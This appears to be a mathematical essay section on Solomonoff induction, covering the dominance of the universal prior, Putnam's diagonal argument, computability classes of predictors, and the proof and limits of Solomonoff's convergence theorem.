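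S can nevertheless predict coin flips quite well. A program can store n flips by encoding n and then listing the bits. This takes n + K(n) bits plus a constant, whereas the fair coin has a log loss of exactly n bits. The regret of S relative to the coin is therefore at most K(n) plus a constant. Since K(n) is never much more than 2 log₂ n, the bound is about 40 bits after a million flips, ignoring the constant. The actual regret may be lower, because programs that store more than n bits also contribute, and the larger number can have a shorter description than n.

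The same limit applies to every other hypothesis. Adding the "stop after n bits" instruction from the proof by Wood and colleagues makes any program self-contained and lengthens it by K(n) bits plus a constant. So on every string of length n, the log loss of S exceeds that of M by at most K(n) plus a constant.

But S does not dominate the fair coin, so no constant can limit the regret for all n. To prove this, suppose that for some c > 0, S(x) is at least c/2ⁿ for every string x of every length n. The weights of all the programs add up to at most one, so some finite number N of them have all but at most c/2 of the total weight. These N programs can print the beginnings of at most N strings of length n. The values of S for the other strings, of which there are at least 2ⁿ − N, therefore add up to at most c/2. But by assumption they add up to at least c × (2ⁿ − N)/2ⁿ, which is a contradiction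 when 2ⁿ is greater than 2N, because this sum is then more than c/2.

With M, the regret relative to the coin is at most the length of the code for a machine that copies its input. With S, a program has to encode how many bits it will copy, and the number of bits needed to encode this has no upper limit. Averaged over many flips, the difference is tiny, but theorems that rely on dominance apply to M and don't automatically apply to S.

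### Does the best hypothesis keep growing on random data?

*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method as combining the predictions of all programs that output the data so far. One commenter objected that, as far as anyone knows, no finite program would output what a quantum random number generator produces. Another thought the method could handle such data, but a third replied that the shortest working hypothesis would keep getting longer. This led to a dispute about whether a hypothesis is a complete program or a probability distribution.

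Suppose that the data are 1,000 flips of a fair coin, and that the machine that copies its input has a ten-bit code. There are two ways to describe its contribution to M:

| | Complete program | Probability distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the hypothesis | 1,010 bits | 10 bits |
| Prior weight | 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰ |
| Probability it gives to the data | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Weight × probability | 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰ |

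The hypothesis grows by one bit with each flip if it is written as a complete program, so the reader who said that it keeps growing was right in this sense. It stays at ten bits if it is written as a distribution. Only the last row affects the predictions, and it is the same in both columns.

One participant objected that nothing in the input marks where the code ends and the data begin. A universal machine can run interpreters (programs that run other programs), so the same bits can be data for one program and code for another. The objection is correct, and it is another reason the weights are not unique. One could count the first fifteen bits as the hypothesis, which would make it "these five flips, followed by a fair coin". The sum is the same however one divides the input, so the choice affects how we describe the hypothesis but not what M predicts. The same participant suggested that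 a theory like quantum mechanics corresponds to the shared beginning of many programs, which convert the random bits after that beginning into observations with the right probabilities.

Programs that memorise the data also contribute to M, but their weight becomes negligible compared with the coin hypothesis in the long run. Beyond the flips themselves, storing n flips takes about K(n) bits, while the copying machine needs only its ten-bit code. So after n flips, a program that has stored exactly those flips has less weight than the coin hypothesis by a factor of 2^(K(n) − 10), up to a constant factor. This gap grows without bound because K(n) eventually exceeds any fixed number.

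### Would another level add anything?

A prior over programs is thus already a prior over distributions, so there is no need for a separate one. One could still try to spread weights over different universal priors, perhaps to avoid choosing a single universal machine.

Young proves that mixing universal mixtures gives no new priors, because multiplying the weights at the two levels turns the result into an ordinary universal mixture. If a prior has weight 1/4 and gives the fair coin a weight of 1/8, it contributes 1/32 to the coin's total weight. Young also shows that every universal mixture has a two-level form, so the two sets of priors are identical. Averaging over universal machines therefore gives the prior of some other universal machine, and replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights.

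Young nevertheless argues that the extra level is useful for learning from a collection of separate sequences, such as the documents that train a language model. Joining the documents into one long string can introduce irrelevant patterns, for example if they are in alphabetical order. His two-level predictor instead updates the weights of the universal priors after each document and then treats the next document as a fresh start, so the order of the documents doesn't matter. Its total extra log loss relative to the true source is at most the negative logarithm of the source's weight, however many documents there are.

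This is a different way to use the prior, and it assumes that the documents are independent draws from one source. An ordinary universal prior can learn the same thing from the documents joined into one string. If the documents all have the same length and a program can approximate the upper-level weights from below, the two-level predictor is a lower semicomputable semimeasure over joined strings. The ordinary mixture therefore includes it as a hypothesis, so the mixture's log loss exceeds the two-level predictor's by at most a constant number of bits.

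## Can any prior cover all possible probability distributions?

No prior can cover all possible probability distributions, because any choice of prior weights produces a single mixture ξ, and there are too many distributions for one mixture to dominate them all. Even the weaker goal of predicting well under every distribution is impossible, because every predictor does badly on some sequence that another predictor gets entirely right.

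### More coins than one prior can dominate

For every θ between 0 and 1, there is a possible coin that gives ones with probability θ. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of ones in its tosses almost surely approaches θ. The coin therefore puts all its probability on A(θ), the set of infinite sequences in which the proportion of ones approaches θ. The sets for different values of θ do not overlap, since the proportion of ones in a sequence can't approach two different numbers.

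Suppose that ξ dominates the coin with bias θ, so that ξ(x) is at least c times the coin's probability for every string x. The probabilities of strings determine the probabilities of sets of infinite sequences, so the same inequality holds for A(θ). The coin gives A(θ) probability 1, so ξ gives it at least c. Therefore ξ gives positive probability to a separate set for every coin it dominates.

These probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at most one set can have a probability above 1/2, at most two can have one above 1/3, and in general fewer than n can have one above 1/n. Every positive probability is above 1/n for some whole number n, so we can number all the sets with positive probability by taking those above 1/2 first, then any others above 1/3, and so on. A collection we can number this way is countable. But Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not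 countable, so whatever the prior, the mixture can dominate only countably many of the coins.

A prior can still spread its weight smoothly over the biases, with no positive weight on any single one. If the spread is uniform, the regret relative to any coin is at most log₂(n + 1) bits after n flips, or about 20 bits after a million. The mixture predicts well, but it doesn't dominate the coins because this limit grows with n. Dominance is therefore a stricter requirement than good prediction, at least for coins.

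### A bad sequence for every predictor

The second argument applies to any predictor. We can build a sequence one bit at a time, always adding the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The predictor never gives the bit that occurs a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least n bits after n steps. Assigning probability one half to each bit would do at least as well. Yet the measure that puts all its probability on this sequence has zero loss.

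The earlier mixture of all ones, the fair coin and the coin that gives ones three times in four assigns probability 3/4 to a 1 as the first bit, so the bad sequence begins with 0. This rules out the all-ones hypothesis. Both remaining hypotheses always give a 1 probability of at least one half, so the sequence continues with zeros forever.

We could add "all zeros" as a fourth hypothesis and give all four equal weights. The first bit of the bad sequence is still 0, because a 1 has probability 9/16. After that, a 1 has probability 1/4, so the second bit is 1. These two bits rule out both constant sequences. From then on, the mixture always gives a 1 a probability above one half, so the remaining bits are all 0. The new bad sequence is 01000…, and adding it as a fifth hypothesis would produce another bad sequence.

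In machine learning, as Sterkenburg notes, results of this kind go by the name "no free lunch".

### What restricting the class achieves

The coin argument depends on there being uncountably many coins, so it doesn't apply to a countable class of measures. Hutter (2005) notes in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that a weighted sum with positive weights dominates every member of such a class. The computable measures form a countable class, because each has a program. If we list them and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum is a measure that dominates all of them. We can call this sum the plain mixture, to distinguish it from M, which also includes semimeasures. Its regret relative to the tenth measure on the list is at most ten bits on any sequence.

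This does not contradict the second argument. The plain mixture also has a bad sequence, but no program can produce it. If one could, the measure that puts all its probability on that sequence would be computable, and the mixture's regret relative to that measure could not exceed a fixed bound.

Any countable class of measures has a prior that dominates it, but some uncountable classes do too. Suppose someone picks one of two coins, using the first with probability a, and then flips it forever. There are uncountably many possible values of a, but an equal mixture of the two coins is always at least half of each resulting measure, so it dominates them all. M therefore dominates some incomputable measures as well, for example when both coins are computable and a is not.

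### Does this assume that nature is computable?

Sterkenburg suggests that one could defend the restriction to computable measures as an assumption about nature by appealing to a "physical Church–Turing thesis", which holds that nature is computable. This is a much bolder claim than Church's hypothesis about algorithms.

The assumption requires only that the probabilities be computable, not the outcomes. An infinite sequence of fair coin flips is almost surely incomputable, because there are only countably many computable sequences and a fair coin gives each of them probability zero. But the fair coin is still a computable measure. A genuinely random physical process is therefore compatible with the assumption, as long as a program can calculate its probabilities.

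Almost all real numbers are incomputable. A coin's bias drawn uniformly from the real numbers between 0 and 1 would be incomputable with probability one. Someone who regards physical constants as arbitrary real numbers has no reason to expect that programs can calculate them.

Observation can't settle whether the source of the data is computable, because every finite record is the output of some program. Even if a coin's bias is incomputable, there are computable biases so close to it that a million flips would not reveal the difference. This supports Sterkenburg's view that the claim of computability is hard to evaluate. It also suggests that wrongly assuming computability need not make predictions much worse, and M does predict well for coins with incomputable biases.

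Restricting the predictors instead of nature avoids such claims. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will work, but hoped to show that it works if any method does. The regret bound gives the plain mixture a similar property, even on incomputable sequences.

But if the competitors are the methods that people could program, the winner should be one of them. The plain mixture is not.

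### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The proof goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who directed it against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Carnap wanted to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis as a probability fixed by logic alone, which a perfectly rational person would have to adopt. Putnam wrote his criticism in the mid-1950s and published it in 1963.

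Putnam set two conditions for such a method: it should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. He then proved that no method meets both. His original proof was somewhat involved, but the idea fits in a few steps:

1. Suppose that a program can calculate a predictor's probabilities to any desired accuracy.
2. Before any bits have arrived, calculate the probability of a 1 to within 0.1. If the result is at least one half, write 0. Otherwise, write 1. In both cases, the predictor gives the written bit a probability of at most 0.6.
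3. Give the predictor the string written so far, and choose the next bit in the same way. Continue forever.
4. Steps 2 and 3 are instructions that a program can follow, so the resulting sequence is computable.
5. The predictor never gives the correct next bit more than 0.6, so it never detects the pattern. Its log loss grows by at least 0.73 bits per step, while a program for the sequence predicts it with no loss.

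This is the earlier bad sequence with a small margin of error. The margin is needed because a program that can only approximate a number can't always determine whether that number is exactly one half.

The plain mixture meets Putnam's first condition, so it must violate the second. Therefore, no program can list all the computable measures, because we could then calculate the plain mixture to any accuracy by adding up enough terms. Listing all programs is easy, but most of them don't compute measures. A program may give sensible probabilities for every string up to a thousand bits and then run forever on the next one, and no test detects all such programs.

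Carnap never accepted the second condition in general. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg 2018) reports that he thought degrees of confirmation were not computable in general, because inductive logic contains deductive logic, and no algorithm can decide every question of deductive logic in a rich enough language. He expected them to be computable only in restricted cases. Sterkenburg considers it not entirely fair to read Carnap as seeking a universal prediction method, although much of Carnap's writing suggests that reading.

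Putnam also objected more broadly that good predictions require theories and that no fixed rule can replace the scientists who invent them. He preferred a method that tests hypotheses as people propose them. If someone proposes a true computable hypothesis, the method eventually accepts it and never gives it up. Carnap agreed that theories are needed and replied that his systems so far covered only simple languages for describing observations.

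Putnam's own argument applies to his method if a program supplies the proposals. The program and the testing procedure then form a computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence that they never learn to predict, and so the program never proposes the right hypothesis for that sequence. Human proposals would avoid the problem only if no program could imitate how people come up with them.

### Levin's wider class

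Levin's way around the diagonal argument has a simpler counterpart for functions on the whole numbers. Suppose that a program could list all computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that give a value for every number. We could then define a new function,

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

This function is computable and has a value for every n, so it should be on the list. But it differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on, so it can't be on the list. This is called a diagonal argument because the changed values lie on the diagonal of a table with one row for each function.

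The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that have no value for some numbers because their programs run forever on them. Then g(n) is undefined whenever fₙ(n) is. A program can list all these functions by listing all programs, without checking which ones always finish.

Semimeasures play the same role for probabilities. A program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with repetitions, by listing all monotone machines, including those that stop printing. A universal mixture of these semimeasures, such as M, is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure and dominates all the others.

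Levin had to weaken both conditions, allowing lost probability and requiring only approximation from below. Hutter explains why the second change is not enough on its own. A measure's probabilities for all strings of length n add up to exactly one, so the probability of one string is one minus the probabilities of the others. Lower bounds that rise toward the others' probabilities therefore give an upper bound that falls toward this one's, so a measure that a program can approximate from below is already computable. With M, the total for strings of length n falls short of one by an unknown amount, so the subtraction gives no such upper bound.

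M is not computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* by applying the diagonal argument to M. If a program could calculate M, it could also construct a sequence whose first t bits have probability at most about 2⁻ᵗ under M. But M dominates the computable measure that puts all its probability on this sequence, so the probability M gives those bits must stay above some fixed positive number for every t. This contradicts the 2⁻ᵗ bound when t is large.

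### How far the trick extends

Hutter considers seven classes of measures and semimeasures, which differ in how computable their members have to be. For every pair of classes, he determines whether some member of the first dominates every member of the second. Four basic results settle all 49 cases, and the table gives the most important cases.

| Class to dominate | By a computable measure or semimeasure? | By a lower semicomputable semimeasure? | By a limit-computable measure? | By any measure at all? |
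| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computable measures | No | Yes, M | Yes, normalised M | Yes |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | No | Yes, M | Yes, normalised M | Yes |
| Limit-computable measures | No | No | No | Yes |

The last column contains only "yes" because all three classes are countable. The "no" entries in the first column follow from Putnam's argument.

The last row fails for a similar reason, but the argument now involves a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program halts. Hutter shows that the limit-computable functions are exactly those that a program with this oracle could calculate to any accuracy. Putnam's argument still works if both the predictor and the procedure that builds the bad sequence can use the oracle. The bad sequence is then limit-computable, so no limit-computable predictor can dominate every limit-computable measure.

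We could allow a stronger oracle that answers halting questions about programs that use the first oracle. Repeating this step produces the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how strong an oracle they require. Sterkenburg points out that the diagonal arguments apply at every level, so moving up the hierarchy never yields a predictor that is universal for its own level.

Among Hutter's seven classes, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest class that any limit-computable predictor can dominate. He thinks this is why they have a special role. But he also notes that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had found a larger natural class that also contains a mixture that dominates all its members.

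There is no largest class of this kind. By the last row of the table, any limit-computable measure ξ fails to dominate some limit-computable measure μ. The average of ξ and μ is also limit-computable, and it dominates μ as well as everything that ξ dominates. We can repeat this step forever, so we can always include more than any given mixture does.

### Why the predictions are harder to compute than the prior

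A predictor has to give the probability that the next bit is 1 after a string x, which for M is M(x1) divided by M(x). A program can approximate both numbers from below, but this doesn't give a lower bound on their ratio, because the ratio rises when the estimate of M(x1) rises and falls when the estimate of M(x) rises.

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no cleverer method can avoid this, because M's conditional predictions are not lower semicomputable. Leike later replaced their proof with a shorter one by Sterkenburg, which is another diagonal argument. Suppose that a program could approximate the predictions from below. Then build a sequence as follows:

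1. Write ones, and keep improving the estimates of M's prediction after each of them, until one of the estimates shows that the next 1 has a probability above one half.
2. Write a 0 at that point instead.
3. Go back to writing ones, and repeat.

The search in step 1 always ends, because a sequence that continues with ones forever is computable, and M's probability for the next bit of a computable sequence approaches one. The whole procedure is a program, so the sequence it produces is also computable, and M's probability for its next bit should approach one too. But the sequence contains infinitely many zeros to which M gave a probability of less than one half, which is a contradiction.

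The predictions are still limit-computable, with or without normalisation. Leike calls a program that produces such guesses an anytime algorithm, because one can stop it at any time and take its current answer.

Leaving out every program that prints only finitely many bits would make the prior harder to compute. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines the resulting prior is not even limit-computable. To find out whether a program prints forever, we would have to check for every n that it eventually prints an nth bit. This requires answering infinitely many halting questions, which is too hard even for a program that can revise its output.

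### Is Solomonoff's class the right one?

Hutter begins his case for M by observing that the larger a class is, the less restrictive it is to assume that it contains the true source. He concedes that a predictor doesn't have to belong to its own class, and that what matters is whether it is computable in some sense. M is computable at least in the sense that a program can approximate it from below. The plain mixture can't be approximated this way, because it is an incomputable measure, and any measure that a program can approximate from below is computable.

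Sterkenburg replies that the standard should apply to the predictions. Whether the possible prediction methods are the computable ones or the limit-computable ones, none of them is universal. M does nearly as well as every rival only if the rivals are the predictors that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures. He finds this an unnatural way to define the methods someone could use.

He also asks what using M would involve. A forecaster must eventually stop improving the estimate and announce a probability. If a program can decide when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can decide this, the method is not computable. Approximations may still be useful, but they lack M's universality.

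If we give up the demand for computability, Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer M to the plain mixture. The plain mixture also dominates every computable measure, and it is a proper measure, with no lost probability to explain. Using it amounts to assuming that the source is computable, which seems more natural to him than assuming that the source is a machine that may stop printing. He is not persuaded that lost probability represents the chance that the sequence ends, because the bits themselves could encode the ending.

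His case is stronger than it first appears, because the plain mixture can also be limit-computable. We can list all programs and treat each as a source of increasingly accurate probabilities for increasingly long strings. If a program stops producing probabilities, or produces some that no measure could fit, we replace its output from that point on with the probabilities of a computable measure that agrees with its earlier output. The resulting list contains all the computable measures and nothing else.

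A program can't always determine whether another program will produce more output, but it can use the replacement provisionally and withdraw it if more output appears. For any given string and accuracy, only finitely many of these provisional choices matter, and each eventually stops changing. The plain mixture's predictions are therefore no harder to compute than M's, at least in this classification.

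M still has a technical advantage, since many proofs rely on a program that can approximate the probabilities of strings from below. Examples include the proofs of the upper limit on the probability of a zero after n ones and of the equivalence between weighting programs and weighting distributions. These are reasons to use M in mathematics, but they do not show that a predictor has to include semimeasures.

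Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method can be universal. This is compatible with Hutter's results, because Sterkenburg requires a method to meet both of Putnam's conditions, while Hutter asks which classes a single semimeasure can dominate. Those who treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal have already given up the condition that the method be computable. They need the prior to dominate the computable measures, and both mixtures do.

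## What does the convergence theorem guarantee, and what does it assume?

Dominance matters because it makes a mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978 concerns a source that produces bits according to a computable measure μ. At step t, write pₜ for the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and mₜ for the probability that M gives it. The theorem limits the total squared error over the whole infinite sequence:

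E[(m₁ − p₁)² + (m₂ − p₂)² + (m₃ − p₃)² + …] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ) + constant.

E is the average over all sequences the source could produce, weighted by their probabilities under μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes μ, and (ln 2)/2 is about 0.35. The constant depends on the universal machine but not on μ.

A sum of infinitely many squares can be finite only if its terms approach zero, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Hutter finds it astonishing that a single function can do this for every computable distribution. He explains that different sources typically produce different sequences, so the past bits contain the information M needs.

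### The proof

The proof starts from dominance. For every string x, M(x) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x). Taking natural logarithms gives

ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 + constant.

This is the regret bound again, with the log loss in natural units instead of bits.

The average of the left side over all strings of length n, weighted by their probability under μ, is the relative entropy of μ with respect to M, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Since the inequality holds for every string, it also holds for the average, so the total relative entropy is at most K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant, however large n is.

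The chain rule then divides this total among the steps. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is a sum with one term per bit. At a step where the true probability of a 1 is p and M's is m, the average of this term is at least

d(p, m) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

The term would equal d(p, m) if M's probabilities for 0 and 1 added up to one. They can add up to less, so M may give 0 a probability below 1 − m, which can only make the term larger. The sum of the expected values of d over all steps is therefore at most the total relative entropy.

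Finally, Pinsker's inequality relates d to the squared error:

d(p, m) ≥ 2(p − m)².

For example, if p is 0.75 and m is 0.5, d is 0.131 and the right side is 0.125. To prove the inequality, we hold p fixed and move m away from it. Both sides are zero when m = p. The slope of the left side is (m − p)/(m(1 − m)), and the slope of the right side is 4(m − p). Since m(1 − m) is never more than 1/4, the left side grows at least as fast as the right whether m moves above or below p.

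Twice the expected sum of squared errors is therefore at most K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant, and dividing by two gives the theorem.

### What the bound means in numbers

Suppose the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, and ignore the constant. The expected total squared error is then at most about 35. Every step at which M's probability is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,500. For errors above 0.01, the limit is about 350,000 steps. A 100-bit program is very short. If μ needs 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), the limit for errors above 0.1 rises to about 280,000 steps.

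These are limits on averages, and an unlucky run could have many more errors. An average of 3,500 only guarantees a 99% probability that the number stays below 350,000. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, prove a much stronger limit. They measure the error at each step by the Hellinger distance, which adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The probability that the total error over all steps exceeds K(μ) × ln 2 by a given amount falls exponentially with that amount. For normalised predictions, the squared error is never more than the Hellinger distance. For a 100-bit μ, their result therefore implies a 99% probability that at most about 7,900 steps have an error above 0.1.

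Hutter points out that none of this determines when the errors occur. The 3,500 steps could all come at the start or be scattered over the first billion bits. He corrects a standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, which claimed that the expected squared error at step t falls to zero faster than 1/t. This would follow if the error never increased, but it can. Suppose the squared error is 1/√t whenever t is a perfect cube (1, 8, 27 and so on) and zero otherwise. The squared errors add up to only about 2.6, but at every cube after the first, the squared error is greater than 1/t.

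The theorem also concerns the difference between two probabilities, which can be tiny even when their ratio is enormous. Hutter and Muchnik consider a source that prints a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³). With a probability of about 45%, it never prints a 1. After a long run of zeros, M gives a 1 a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), which is at least a constant times 1/n². M's estimate is then too high by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. After a million zeros, this factor is around a million or more, ignoring constants. The difference between the two probabilities still approaches zero because both of them do, but an insurer who used M to price a policy against a 1 would charge far too much.

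This problem affects only bits that don't occur, because for those that do, the ratio of M's probability to the true probability approaches 1 with probability 1.

### When the source is a single sequence

If μ puts all its probability on one computable sequence, there is nothing to average over, and a simpler argument gives a better bound. Let a be the probability that M gives to the correct next bit, so that the error is 1 − a. This is never more than −ln a, the log loss in natural units. The total error is therefore no more than M's total log loss, which is at most

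K(μ) × ln 2 + constant.

This bound sums the errors without squaring them, so small errors add more to the total. For a 100-bit description, again ignoring the constant, the total error is at most about 69. Fewer than 700 steps can have an error above 0.1, compared with 3,500 in the general case.

We can also bound the number of mistakes. Suppose that a 100-bit program on the machine that defines M prints the sequence, which could be the binary digits of π. M then assigns every beginning of the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the string so far falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times. Someone who always bets on the bit with probability above one half, and bets either way if neither bit has that, therefore loses at most 100 bets over the whole infinite sequence, even without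 knowing what the sequence is.

### What the learner does not need

M is the same function for every source, so the learner needs no prior information about μ. The bits need not be independent, and the source may change its behaviour over time.

The learner doesn't have to identify μ either. For example, one measure might give the first bit a 60% chance of being 1 and another a 40% chance, with every later bit a fair coin flip under both. If the measures start with equal weights and the first bit is a 1, their weights become 60% and 40%. The weights never change after that, because both measures give every later bit the same probability. The learner never finds out which measure is true, but its predictions are exactly right from the second bit onwards.

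The proof requires only that μ have some positive weight. If a mixture gives μ the weight w, the same steps limit the expected total squared error to

½ ln(1/w).

For an equal-weight mixture of all ones, the fair coin and the biased coin, this bound is 0.55, whichever of the three is the source. K(μ) appears in Solomonoff's version only because M gives μ a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)).

### What the theorem assumes

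Unlike the regret bound, the convergence theorem assumes that the data come from a source with some distribution μ, because otherwise there are no true probabilities for the predictions to approach. It also assumes that μ is computable, because K(μ) is undefined if no program computes μ.

A less obvious assumption is that μ is the distribution of the entire sequence. In the harbour master's logbook, μ has to give the probabilities of the ships' arrivals as well as the heights of the tides. Suppose that describing the tides takes 500 bits, and describing a complicated shipping schedule takes another 100,000. The theorem limits the expected total squared error to about 35,000. If the logbook contained only the tides, the limit would be about 170. Because the larger limit covers both kinds of entry, the theorem allows almost all the error to be on the tides. Proving a better guarantee for the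 tides alone requires a different argument.

K(μ) measures the complexity of the probabilities, not of the outcomes. If each day's arrivals depend on a few coin flips, a short program can calculate their probabilities, even though a complete list of the arrivals would be very long. Randomness in the arrivals therefore adds little to the bound, but a detailed timetable can add a lot, even if the arrivals follow it exactly.

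### Why convergence is also slow

Hutter and Muchnik call the convergence fast because the expected number of errors of any given size is finite. In another sense it is slow, because M's error on the sequence of all ones exceeds every computable rate infinitely often. A computable rate here is a function r(n) that a program can calculate and that falls to zero, such as 1/n or 1/log n.

To prove this, recall that M assigns a probability of about 2^(−K(n)) to a zero after n ones. Suppose this error stayed below r(n) from some point on.

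1. Given a number k, a program can search for the first n at which r(n) is below 2⁻ᵏ.
2. M's error at this n would also be below 2⁻ᵏ when k is large, so K(n) would have to be at least k minus a constant.
3. But the program needs only k to find n, and it can encode k in about 2 log₂ k bits. K(n) is therefore at most 2 log₂ k plus a constant.
4. For k = 1,000, this is about 20 bits instead of 1,000. When k is large enough, the constants no longer matter, and the two limits on K(n) contradict each other.

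So no program can compute, for every error level, a step after which M's errors stay below that level, even when the sequence is all ones. The occasional large errors come at steps n that have very short descriptions.

This result limits the theorem's practical use. An observer who knew K(μ) could calculate how many large errors to expect in total, but not when they would end.

### Random sequences on which M fails

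Convergence with probability one allows exceptions, as long as the source has zero probability of producing any of them. A fair coin gives every infinite sequence a probability of zero, so any particular sequence could be an exception. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that all the exceptions have an obvious pattern, like an endless run of ones, or that M converges on every sequence that looks like coin flips.

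Per Martin-Löf gave the usual way to make this precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, such as having the right proportion of ones in the long run. Levin showed that this is equivalent to there being a constant c such that M(x) is at most c × μ(x) for every beginning x of the sequence. This means the sequence has no pattern that would let M's total log loss fall more than a fixed number of bits below μ's.

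Li and Vitányi's textbook stated that M converges on all such sequences. Hutter's *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability* (2003) asked whether this was true. The published proof assumed that the ratio M(x)/μ(x) approaches a limit as x gets longer, but randomness only guarantees that the ratio stays between two bounds. Hutter and Muchnik then showed that the statement is false for some universal priors.

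Their counterexample uses a fair coin and any universal prior M. They build a sequence α one bit at a time. The nth bit is 0 if M assigns a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ to the earlier bits followed by 0, and otherwise it is 1. M's probability for the first n bits of α therefore never exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, the coin's probability for them, so α is random.

Next, they define a semimeasure ν that spreads probability as the fair coin does over the sequences that come before α in alphabetical order, and gives none to those that come after. A program can approximate ν from below, because better estimates of M can only move the estimate of α later in this order. Whenever the next bit of α is 0, every continuation that has a 1 there comes after α, so ν predicts the 0 with certainty.

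They then mix the two, with weight 1/9 on M and 8/9 on ν. The mixture is still a universal prior because it is never less than a ninth of M. But whenever α has a 0 followed by a 1, the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, while the true probability is 1/2. In a random sequence, a 0 followed by a 1 begins at a quarter of all positions, so the predictions never converge.

This is consistent with the regret bound, which limits only the total loss. On α, the new prior's total log loss always stays within a fixed number of bits of the coin's. The new prior predicts some bits of α better than the coin does and others worse, and these differences cancel in the total but don't shrink.

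Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, prove that every universal mixture fails to converge on some random sequence, so choosing a different universal machine does not help. They leave open whether a universal prior that is not a mixture could avoid the problem. They also show that at every 0 in α, the sum of M's unnormalised predictions for 0 and 1 is below one by at least a fixed amount, so M never comes to behave like a proper measure on this sequence. Both this paper and Hutter and Muchnik's take the fair coin as the source. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, to other computable measures that satisfy a boundedness condition.

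A fair coin has zero probability of producing a sequence like α, and no program can produce one either. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that every universal prior converges on sequences that pass a stricter set of tests, those that a program with a halting oracle can carry out. So convergence can fail only on sequences with a regularity that such a program could detect.

Hutter and Muchnik give another reason to consider the plain mixture of all computable measures. They prove that, with suitable, quickly falling weights, its predictions converge to those of any computable μ on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random with respect to μ. They also construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure that does the same, though it does not dominate all the others. The guarantee for an individual sequence is much weaker than Solomonoff's average one, because their bound on the plain mixture's total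 error is doubly exponential in the complexity of μ. Even a 10-bit description of μ could give a bound with hundreds of digits.

### Does the preference for short programs do the work?

Advocates of Solomonoff induction often credit its success to Occam's razor. Shorter programs get more weight, and from this Hutter derives a rough rule that M gives a continuation a high probability if and only if the continuation is easy to explain given the data so far.

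Hutter warns against taking the rule too literally, because it relies on approximations that can be wrong by a constant factor. A single bit is so simple that an error of this size can be larger than the effect. We also can't replace M(x) with 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. This formula expresses a preference for simplicity more directly, but it isn't a semimeasure and doesn't obey the chain rule exactly, so the proof fails.

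Sterkenburg argues that dominance alone explains the convergence in the theorem. Any positive weights on the computable measures produce a mixture that converges to the true probabilities, and he thinks Occam's razor adds nothing to this explanation. Convergence without a guaranteed rate requires less than dominance. He cites a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which requires only that the mixture give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ.

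The proof supports him on convergence, since it uses a program's length only to determine a weight. But K(μ) appears in the bound, so advocates can reply that simplicity explains the speed of learning. The total squared error of M's predictions is at most 35 for a source with a 100-bit description and about 350,000 for one with a million-bit description.

That difference depends on the choice of weights, though. Suppose we mix M with a source ν whose description has a million bits, giving each a weight of one half. The limit for ν falls from 350,000 to 0.35, while the limit for every other source rises by only 0.35. This prior is far better than M if ν is the true source and negligibly worse if it isn't. Sterkenburg also observes that any assignment of probabilities corresponds to a system of codes in which more probable items have shorter codes. The new prior therefore favours simplicity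 too, in a language where ν has a one-bit code.

We can't do the same for all complicated sources, because the weights can't add up to more than one. There is an argument that no other way of distributing the weights can do better overall, as long as a program can approximate the prior from below.

Let ρ be a rival prior of this kind, and suppose that it dominates μ with a constant w. M dominates ρ with a constant of about 2^(−K(ρ)), so it dominates μ with a constant of about 2^(−K(ρ)) × w. M's limit on the total squared error therefore exceeds the rival's by at most

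(ln 2)/2 × K(ρ) + constant.

If a 20-bit program can approximate ρ, the extra amount is about 7 plus the constant. This amount is the same for every source, however complicated. In this sense, M has the best bounds of any lower semicomputable prior.

However, the allowance can be large. If the rival is μ itself, it makes no errors when μ is the source, and the allowance is as large as the whole bound in Solomonoff's theorem. So the argument shows that no single rival can improve on M's bounds by more than a fixed amount across all sources, but not that M is close to the best predictor for any particular source.

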